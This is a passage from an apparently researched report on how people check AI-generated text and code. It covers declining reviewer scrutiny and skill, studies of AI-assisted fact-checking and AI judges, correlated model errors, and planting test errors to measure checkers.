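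The same ambiguity would arise with factual text. Suppose a tool is initially wrong half the time, and the even-handed checker from the opening example passes 50% of its claims at first and 56% a few months later. If the tool's error rate has dropped to 40%, 8 wrong claims in every 100 now get through, down from 10. If the tool hasn't changed and the checker has begun passing 12% of claims unread, 15 wrong claims in every 100 get through. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so the organisation has to recheck some of the approved claims to find out which has happened.

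Measuring how much people check won't settle the question either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic test that told people what was wrong, and in the last two it had a flaw that the test didn't detect.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden flaws (39%), although they did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this flaw, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example never would. In 23 of the tasks, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. When people missed a flaw, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5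 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

This experiment lasted one session, so it can't show a decline over months, but it shows how someone can stay busy without examining what matters. A newsroom checker might do the same by opening every link but never reading the relevant passage.

Checkers of factual text could become less careful faster than code reviewers do. When code crashes or fails a test, its reviewer sees the error without searching for it. An officer who passes a wrong figure in a council briefing may never learn of the mistake, so the tool seems better than it is. Open-source reviewers can also leave a request for someone else, which a compliance officer with a fixed queue can't do. Few offices keep records like GitHub's, but an office could log which sources a checker opened for each claim and compare the first month with the sixth.

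### Do checkers become less able?

As tools take over drafting, people get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart. Most (82%) said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and over the six months their work shifted modestly towards checking. These findings are self-reported and don't show whether anyone's skills declined.

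In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested people's skills directly. At the MIT Media Lab, they had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

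Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The first-session score also came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a fall from before the study started. Scores from the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, are a better measure of lasting skill. They fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7).

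People mostly did worse just after using the chatbot and had largely recovered by the next session. Tiredness or boredom could explain this, since the unaided test always came at the end of a 40-minute session and repeated a task they had already done twice. The study had no group that did the same task without AI. Twelve conversations in a month also seem too few to weaken a skill.

At that point in the session, people seem to have become worse at telling fakes from real items, not just less willing to call something fake, because they got fewer of the fakes right but about as many of the real items.

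The most widely cited evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious spots. Doctors then used the software for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

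In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced at their centres and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and chance alone may not have decided who had a colonoscopy without AI after the change. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. More importantly, the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If they hurried when the software was off, they would have found fewer adenomas even with their skill intact, and the fall would reflect a loss of scrutiny. Doctors found about as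 many advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most, per colonoscopy after the change (0.063) as before (0.062).

Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before they had AI and 30.0% after losing it. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

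This doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors, whose rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The interval around that result is wide enough to include a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Taishi Okumura's team installed AI in half of the examination rooms at a Japanese hospital and followed the results for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

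Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have come to expect its help, while the Norwegians had given it up completely. That would fit the recovery between sessions in the MIT study. But the Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and they didn't get worse. So continued use of AI on other days can't be the whole explanation, and the Polish doctors' decline may be partly due to differences between patients or shorter inspections.

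AI might even help people who are still learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better later, though six doctors are too few to settle the matter. The evidence that checkers lose skill permanently is weak. The evidence that they do worse when help they have come to expect is missing is somewhat better, so an organisation should allow for poorer checking on days when the tool is unavailable.

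### When a bad tool keeps people alert

A tool that is wrong half the time should slow the loss of both scrutiny and skill, if people can see its mistakes. Someone who reviews 50 claims a day from such a tool meets about 25 wrong ones, compared with one every two days if the tool is wrong one time in a hundred. Each error they notice gives them practice and a reason to keep looking.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, turns this idea into a model. People start with the accuracy someone has told them and adjust it as they see results:

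perceived accuracy = (κ × stated accuracy + answers seen to be right) ÷ (κ + answers seen)

Here κ is the weight that person gives the stated figure, measured in observations. It is unrelated to the κ in the search model. People check a tool more often when it seems less accurate, and each genuine check makes them better at judging on their own. An assistant that sometimes fails could therefore leave people more capable than one that is always right.

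Suppose a vendor says its tool is 96% accurate, a checker gives that figure as much weight as 20 observations of their own, and the tool is really wrong half the time. After checking 100 claims and learning whether each was right, the checker would estimate the tool's accuracy at 58%. But most checkers learn only of the errors they catch. Someone who catches 40% of the errors and counts the rest as correct would estimate 83%. That gives them less reason to check, so they catch fewer errors and their estimate rises further.

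Trattner has simulated the model but not yet tested it on people, and the existing evidence is mixed. Trattner cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. If this is right, a single success undoes the effect of a failure. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

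A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues shows that a high error rate isn't enough to make people check. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students who practised mathematics with a chatbot copied its answers even though it was right only 51% of the time. When they later lost access to it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. Similarly, few participants in the heart-sound experiment described earlier mentioned that the AI had got worse, though it was wrong half the time.

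At the other extreme, Rani and colleagues removed in advance every news item that the MIT chatbot had misjudged, so participants had little reason to doubt it. Showing that frequent errors protect a checker's skill would require comparing a good tool with a bad one over several months, and none of these studies did that.

### What an organisation can do

The simplest measure is to limit how many items each person checks. Little direct evidence supports it, but without a limit, checkers may not have enough time to check each item properly. In the earlier example, a draft takes about 25 minutes to check and repair if the tool is wrong half the time, so six hours of checking covers 14 drafts. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, it covers 38. Setting the same quota for both tools encourages checkers to approve drafts without checking them.

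Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the AI's work. They haven't tested this, and it takes work away from experienced reviewers, who know where the problems usually are. Rotating people between checking and writing from sources seems better than rotating them between two queues of AI text, because it breaks up the checking and gives them practice at the underlying work.

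Yu and colleagues also propose a second look whenever one reviewer approves many items in a row. This suits a tool that is often wrong, because if half its claims are wrong, the even-handed checker has only about a one in a thousand chance of approving any given ten claims in a row. But if 1% are wrong, a checker who catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 2% of correct claims has a 6% chance of approving any given hundred in a row. Long runs of approvals are then normal and are weak evidence of whether the checker is paying attention.

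Regular work without the tool can both preserve a skill and measure it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends that doctors handle some cases without AI for this purpose. It also warns that people tend to get more help with harder cases, so simply comparing aided and unaided work is misleading. The organisation should therefore choose the unaided jobs at random rather than let staff pick the easy ones.

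This need not take much time. In the same example, a draft takes 30 minutes by hand. Doing one in twenty by hand adds an average of 14 seconds per draft if the tool is wrong half the time, and about a minute if it is wrong 5% of the time. Nobody has shown how much unaided work is enough, so one in twenty is only a starting point.

Measuring a decline takes far more data than most teams expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, an organisation needs about 290 wrong claims from each period. That means collecting about 580 claims in each period if the tool is wrong half the time, but about 29,000 if it is wrong one time in a hundred, which is one reason to use planted errors.

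The most encouraging evidence is for practice with feedback. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the other three, and the share of hidden flaws they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They got better at choosing what to check and at recognising a flaw when the evidence showed one, though they didn't check more often. Everyone saw their results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so feedback may improve people's checking without teaching them how often they still fail.

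How much people learn also depends on what they see during practice. Trattner describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned when an AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation. When they decided first and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. In the school experiment, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

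A team could apply this with ten claims a month from its own audits, some wrong and some correct. Checkers would get the claims and access to the sources, but not the tool's reasons or anyone else's verdict. After recording a decision and the passage that supported it, they would see the correct answer and where the evidence was. The set should include errors that earlier checkers missed, because people have no chance to learn from those in ordinary work.

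## Using a second AI system to help the checker

Practice with feedback takes months, and an organisation may hope that a second AI system will improve its checking sooner. The system could help a person judge each item, or it could mark suspicious items beforehand. In either role it will sometimes be wrong, often about the same things as the first tool.

### A test with 416 raters

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each question without help, another three answered it with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three members.

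Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right 65.3%. They often failed on different questions. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7).

In the first kind of help, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without showing how confident Sonnet was in each, so that people wouldn't just take the top one. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then split the open questions further or combined the answers into a final one for the person to review.

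Average accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions.

Some arithmetic shows how the average can hide this. For every 1,000 questions, the results with Sonnet's candidate answers work out as follows:

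| | Right without help | Right with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

With the help, people gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their total fell by only 8. But an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers needs people to correct the wrong ones, not repeat the right ones, and they corrected 44% fewer. The best possible score from choosing between Sonnet's answer and the person's fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

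When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about deception, they did so only 11% of the time. The smaller questions left people little to do. For questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions.

For one question, people had to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. One of the three people without help found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. Gemini had also found it, but its helper showed only the confident answers to smaller questions. The three people with help each started from a different one of those answers, and each named a different wrong director.

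In these comparisons, people with and without help took part in separate studies, and nothing shows that the researchers assigned them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Shi and colleagues tested each kind of help with only one model, so the results can't show which kind is better. They also chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70%, which gave people far more errors to correct than a good workplace tool would.

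The helpers also couldn't search the web, although the models could when they answered the factual questions on their own. This probably explains much of the 26-point drop in accuracy that candidate answers caused on one set of search questions. It is less likely to explain the 6-point drop on the deception questions. On a small set of questions about fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

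If people reacted the same way at every error rate, candidate answers would raise their average accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 31% of the time. If the AI were wrong half the time, their accuracy would fall by about four points. If it were wrong 1% of the time, their accuracy would rise by seven points, but they would still correct fewer of its errors, and the AI's own answers would be far more accurate than theirs.

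### Choosing between a person's answer and the AI's

People can't copy an AI's mistake if they never see its answer. An organisation could collect both answers separately and have a program choose between them, usually by comparing how confident each side is. The program's gain over the AI alone is

gain = share of wrong AI answers replaced by right human ones − share of right AI answers replaced by wrong human ones

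In the study by Shi and colleagues, the people could be right and the program wrong in at most 12.7% of cases, and the reverse could be true in at most 15.5%. Always choosing the people's answer would therefore be 2.8 points less accurate than always choosing the program's, so the program has to recognise the disagreements in which the people are right.

The programs tested were poor at choosing between sources. The study covered 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen with the results already known, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. When all the test questions were pooled, one rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%, but perfect choices would have reached 79.1%.

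Confidence was too weak a guide to whether an answer was right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, the groups' level of agreement scored 64%. Sonnet also made some errors with complete confidence. The researchers asked it each question five times, and on 39 unsafe robot tasks it gave the same wrong answer every time, although people answered correctly. The program kept Sonnet's answer on all 39.

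Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success with a single task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for majority votes among people.

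On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people raised overall accuracy by

280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

This worked because people did better than the AI where the AI was unsure, which isn't always the case. In the newer study, Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet's five answers were split. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these, people were right in 33 of 50 cases on questions about cultures but in only 11 of 28 on reasoning puzzles. An AI's uncertainty is a sign that it may be wrong, but a person may find the same question just as hard. Before sending people the questions its tool is unsure about, an organisation should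 have them answer a sample unaided and compare their score with the tool's.

### What to show the checker

Most organisations will want the checker to see something from the second system. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that compared the main options. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write sentences based on Wikipedia to fool one another. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation with a verdict from GPT-3.5, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

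GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table divides the claims by whether that verdict was right, including for people who never saw it. The last two columns estimate accuracy at other error rates, assuming that people would behave in the same way:

| What people saw | Accuracy, verdict right | Accuracy, verdict wrong | If wrong half the time | If wrong 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
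| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 55% | 61% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 66.5% | 79% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 65% | 87% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 64.5% | 73% |

When the tool is wrong half the time, people check claims most accurately with the paragraphs. When it is rarely wrong, they are more accurate with the explanation and spend one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation is wrong, people who rely on it do worse than people who saw only the claim. The explanation is therefore most convenient when errors are rare, which is also when errors are most likely to be missed.

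Each group had only 16 people, who each saw four or five wrong verdicts on average, so the smaller differences may be chance. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. Of the people who overcame a wrong explanation, 41% did so because it contradicted itself, and a better-written explanation would not give them that clue.

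Adding the paragraphs to the explanation didn't clearly help, although people spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and seem to have read both. Arguments on both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong verdict but also less likely to accept a right one. Many chose the more convincing argument. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. He was fifth, but some people believed the argument in favour, which included the same false ranking.

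Jain and colleagues later compared nine kinds of help with a stronger AI that searched the web. About 70 people tried each one. These are the results for the main kinds on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, compared with people who had no help:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
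| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79%, up from 71%) | No clear effect (64%, from 62%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Arguments on both sides | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. People no longer had to search for evidence, but they still had to draw their own conclusions. When the researchers used majority votes from people with this evidence for the 280 sentences, and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy across all the sentences rose to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, since many of these people had taken part before.

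The arguments on both sides may have failed because they gave people twice as much to read as any other kind of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about better-designed debates.

Showing the AI's confidence didn't protect people from its wrong verdicts, possibly because the confidence was low for all 280 sentences, so people couldn't use it to tell which verdicts to doubt. By contrast, doctors in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial did better when they saw a traffic light on each recommendation and a figure for the model's accuracy.

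As people improved, quoted evidence also stopped clearly helping them with the difficult sentences. People working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. In that later round, showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. An organisation that gives beginners AI help should test a few months later whether they still need it.

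Checkers can also question the AI. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically when this justifies accepting a claim. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies, so asking for a clearer explanation doesn't count. For example, if an AI produces a conference schedule and says it has no clashes, the organiser can pick requirements at random and compare them with the records.

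The value of such spot checks depends heavily on the error rate. If half the claims in a long report are wrong, five random lookups have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. If one claim in a hundred is wrong, the chance is 5%. Doing many more checks makes it more likely that a correct text will be rejected, because people make mistakes. If a checker wrongly fails a correct claim 2% of the time, an error-free text has a 90% chance of passing five checks but only a 36% chance of passing 50. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI systems in the checker's role, so nobody knows how well people would carry it out.

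### AI as a first filter

An AI filter reads everything and passes its warnings to a person. Many of those warnings can be right even when the filter misses many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI research. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and the researchers confirmed 263 (83%). They knew what the AI had flagged when they judged each one, which may have made them more likely to agree.

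To estimate how many mistakes the filter missed, the researchers inserted 90 into five of their own papers. It caught 60% of them. Across 2,500 other papers, it flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. If 83% of those are real and the filter caught 60% of the mistakes there too, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes, and a person who checked every warning would still miss about 2.6 of them.

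How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 357 errors that the researchers had put into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. When asked only for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, Claude found 53.3% and Gemini 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's result hardly changed. Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3%.

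| Type of error in the astrophysics papers | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | Claude Code, detailed instructions | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 71% | 74% |
| General, such as contradictions | 73% | 56% | 82% |
| What a cited paper says | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| All | 61% | 61% | 71% |

Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, did best on numbers because it wrote short programs to recalculate them. It could also download cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which the researchers built, has to fetch each cited paper and compare it with the claim, and it did best on citations. This is a good reason to require a filter to look things up instead of just allowing it to. On the machine-learning papers, fetching made no clear difference, probably because the models had already learned that literature better.

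For most of the AI reviewers, fewer than 10% of warnings on papers without planted errors were clearly false, although warnings about mathematics were much less reliable. This figure is a share of warnings, while the false-alarm rates given earlier are shares of correct items, so the two aren't comparable. AI models did most of the judging in this study, and a person checked the models' verdicts on detected errors for only one paper.

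Skepthical's overall lead may not justify its complexity. It combines models from three companies, but GPT-5.5 alone reached 68.9% with a shorter set of instructions, too close to Skepthical's 70.6% to count as a difference.

### Errors that a filter can't see

All of these planted errors were in text that a checker could read and question. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on omissions in clinical notes, using transcripts of the consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fact. Eight simple designs of AI judge scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

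In real use, there is no correct version of the same note to compare with. Among the designs that scored notes from 0 to 10, the best was almost useless, flagging 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. Designs that judged notes either complete or incomplete flagged about 40% of those with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Listing the facts first, as the Alderwick officer did, worked much better. The researchers tested two ways of doing it:

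| Method | Flagged, fact missing | Flagged, note complete | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 0-to-10 score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The two listing methods are about equally good at telling real omissions from false alarms, and the single prompt catches more omissions mainly because it raises warnings more readily. Some of its advantage over the simple designs may come from extra reasoning time, which those designs didn't have. The lead author works at Composo, whose own AI judge was among those tested and did little better than guessing on omissions.

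Even the better filter does not justify skipping the notes that pass. Suppose that half of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The single prompt would flag about 216 notes, and 40% of the remaining 784 would still lack one. If only 1% of the notes lacked an important fact, the filter would flag about 4 of the 10 incomplete notes and 61 complete ones, and 0.7% of the notes that passed would still be incomplete.

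### Why a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

A second AI system helps the checker less than its accuracy suggests, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 when two sources' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the human groups and a model.

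If two sources have the same error rate e and their mistakes have a correlation of φ (phi), the share of the first one's errors that the second also gets wrong is

e + φ × (1 − e)

| Error rate of each source | Unrelated mistakes | Person and model (0.41) | Two models (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 44% | 62% |
| 1% | 1% | 42% | 60% |

The correlations come from hard questions and may be different for easier ones. But if they hold, two models that are each wrong 1% of the time would share 60 of the 100 errors that each makes in 10,000 yes-or-no answers. They would disagree on about 80 answers, and a person who settled all of these correctly would remove 40 of the first model's errors. That is worthwhile for reviewing 80 answers, but the 60 shared errors would remain, compared with about one if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

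When two AI systems are each wrong half the time, their agreement on a yes-or-no question is no evidence that the answer is right, because they are both wrong as often as they are both right.

A less accurate source can be the more useful second opinion. The human groups were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Choosing perfectly between a model's answers and the people's would have given 78% to 79% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 74.9% for choosing perfectly between the two models. To keep that advantage, the people have to answer without seeing the models' answers.

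The order of work also matters when a filter supports a checker. Suppose a checker working alone catches 80% of errors and a filter catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated and the checker accepts every correct warning, together they catch 92%. But if the checker relaxes when the filter raises no warning, and catches only 40% of the errors the filter missed, together they catch 76%, less than the checker catches alone. A drop that large in the checker's catch rate is plausible, since the catch rate of the mammogram readers described earlier fell by nearly half when the AI missed a cancer.

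An organisation can reduce this risk by having the checker finish before the warnings appear. The filter then saves no checking time, since the checker has already read everything, but it can still catch errors that the checker missed. For fabricated references and wrong sums, an ordinary program may be a better second check than another language model, because its mistakes have different causes from a language model's.

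## Testing the checkers and judging the whole arrangement

Even when a checker catches many errors, an organisation can still be worse off than if it had done the work some other way. Before testing anyone, it has to decide what to compare the results with.

### What counts as success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria. Oversight succeeds if the person and the tool together do better than the tool alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. An arrangement can easily pass one and fail the other. Suppose that a person working alone gets 80% of answers right:

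| | Tool alone | Person alone | Together | Better than the tool? | At least as good as the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong half the time | 50% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Tool wrong 1 time in 100 | 99% | 80% | 95% | No | Yes |

In every 100 answers from the first tool, this checker corrects 24 of the 50 wrong ones and makes 4 of the right ones wrong. In every 100 from the second tool, the checker corrects the only wrong answer but makes 5 right ones wrong.

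The first criterion is easy to pass with a poor tool, and the second with a good one. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was always wrong, so a single right answer was enough to beat it. With a good tool, a person who accepts every answer will do better than they would alone.

The fair comparison for a tool and its checker is with whatever the organisation would otherwise do. The checker has to improve on the tool if the organisation would otherwise publish the output unchecked, while the tool and checker together have to match the staff if they would otherwise write the text by hand. An organisation that could do either should expect the tool and checker to do at least as well as the better option.

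This requires error rates for the tool's raw output, for the same kind of work done by staff without the tool, and for the finished text. The organisation should also record how long the work takes, which neither criterion includes. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He warns that companies are under commercial pressure to report only the three minutes.

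### Planting errors

If the finished text isn't good enough, the organisation needs to know what share of errors its checkers catch, which it can estimate by planting some. If a team catches 26 of 40 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 65%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 50% to 78%, so the team may be missing about 22% to 50% of such errors.

Airports have long tested their security staff in this way. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a forbidden item and learn at once whether it was projected.

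In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,190 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projected items were also more likely to catch the real ones. An earlier study found a modest correlation (0.31) in one data set and none in another, so the new result is helpful but doesn't guarantee that planted errors in text will work as well.

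The same data show how many planted items it takes to judge one person. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance and not from luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the items were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. A standard formula predicts what happens with k times as many items, where r is the original reliability:

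new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Planted errors per checker | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 171 | 0.80 |
| 386 | 0.90 |

Buser and colleagues cite advice that a test should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. If 3% of the 50 claims a checker reviews each day are planted errors, the checker needs 67 working days to see 100 of them and about a year to see 386. Fewer would be enough if office checkers differ from one another more than trained and certified screeners do, which they may. Still, a test with 40 planted errors measures a team better than it measures any one member. On these figures, someone who scores 15 points above average on 40 planted errors should score only about 7 points above average on the next 40.

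Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is too little evidence for any of these, because a checker who catches 80% of errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one out of five.

The test also has to measure false alarms. Lavinda recommends building test cases in pairs, each with a verified version and a copy in which exactly one fact has changed. Lavinda designed this method for testing chatbots, but it suits human checkers too. One checker gets the altered copy, another gets the verified version, and any objection to the verified version is a false alarm.

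### Making planted errors realistic and removing them

Planted errors that look artificial make checkers seem better than they are. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 projected images. In about one image in six, the threat lined up badly with the things around it, which made it easier to find. For example, a laptop, a watch and a belt might lie square to the tray while the bomb lay at an angle. The researchers estimated that without such flaws, the airport's miss rate would rise slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. They recommend projecting threats onto moderately full bags, where misplaced items stand out less.

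The equivalent flaw in a text is an error that contradicts the sentences around it. If someone changes the yearly payment in the Alderwick paragraph but leaves the cost per passenger alone, a checker can catch the error by division without opening the price review. Changing the contract's end date from March 2028 to March 2029 creates no such contradiction.

The best test material is the tool's own past mistakes, particularly those an earlier checker missed. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 images for each type of machine and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. If an organisation reuses the same twenty errors, its checkers will soon recognise them from earlier tests.

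Removing planted errors matters more for text than for luggage, because an error left in the text becomes a real one. An airport screener has to examine the bag again without the projected item, so the test never replaces the real inspection. An office can do the same by keeping the original of every altered claim and giving it to the checker to review after the test. A program should restore the originals and block any document that still contains a planted statement. Someone should also confirm that the number of errors removed equals the number planted. It is safer not to plant errors in work due within the hour.

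Like airport screeners, checkers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where or when. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends sharing anonymised results with the whole team.

Planting errors is most useful for a tool that is rarely wrong, but in that case it also distorts the result. If 1% of claims are wrong and the organisation plants errors in another 3%, errors become about four times as common, and the prevalence effect will probably make the measured catch rate too high. If the tool is wrong half the time, the organisation hardly needs to plant errors, because 80 ordinary claims already contain about 40.

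### Checking the approved items again

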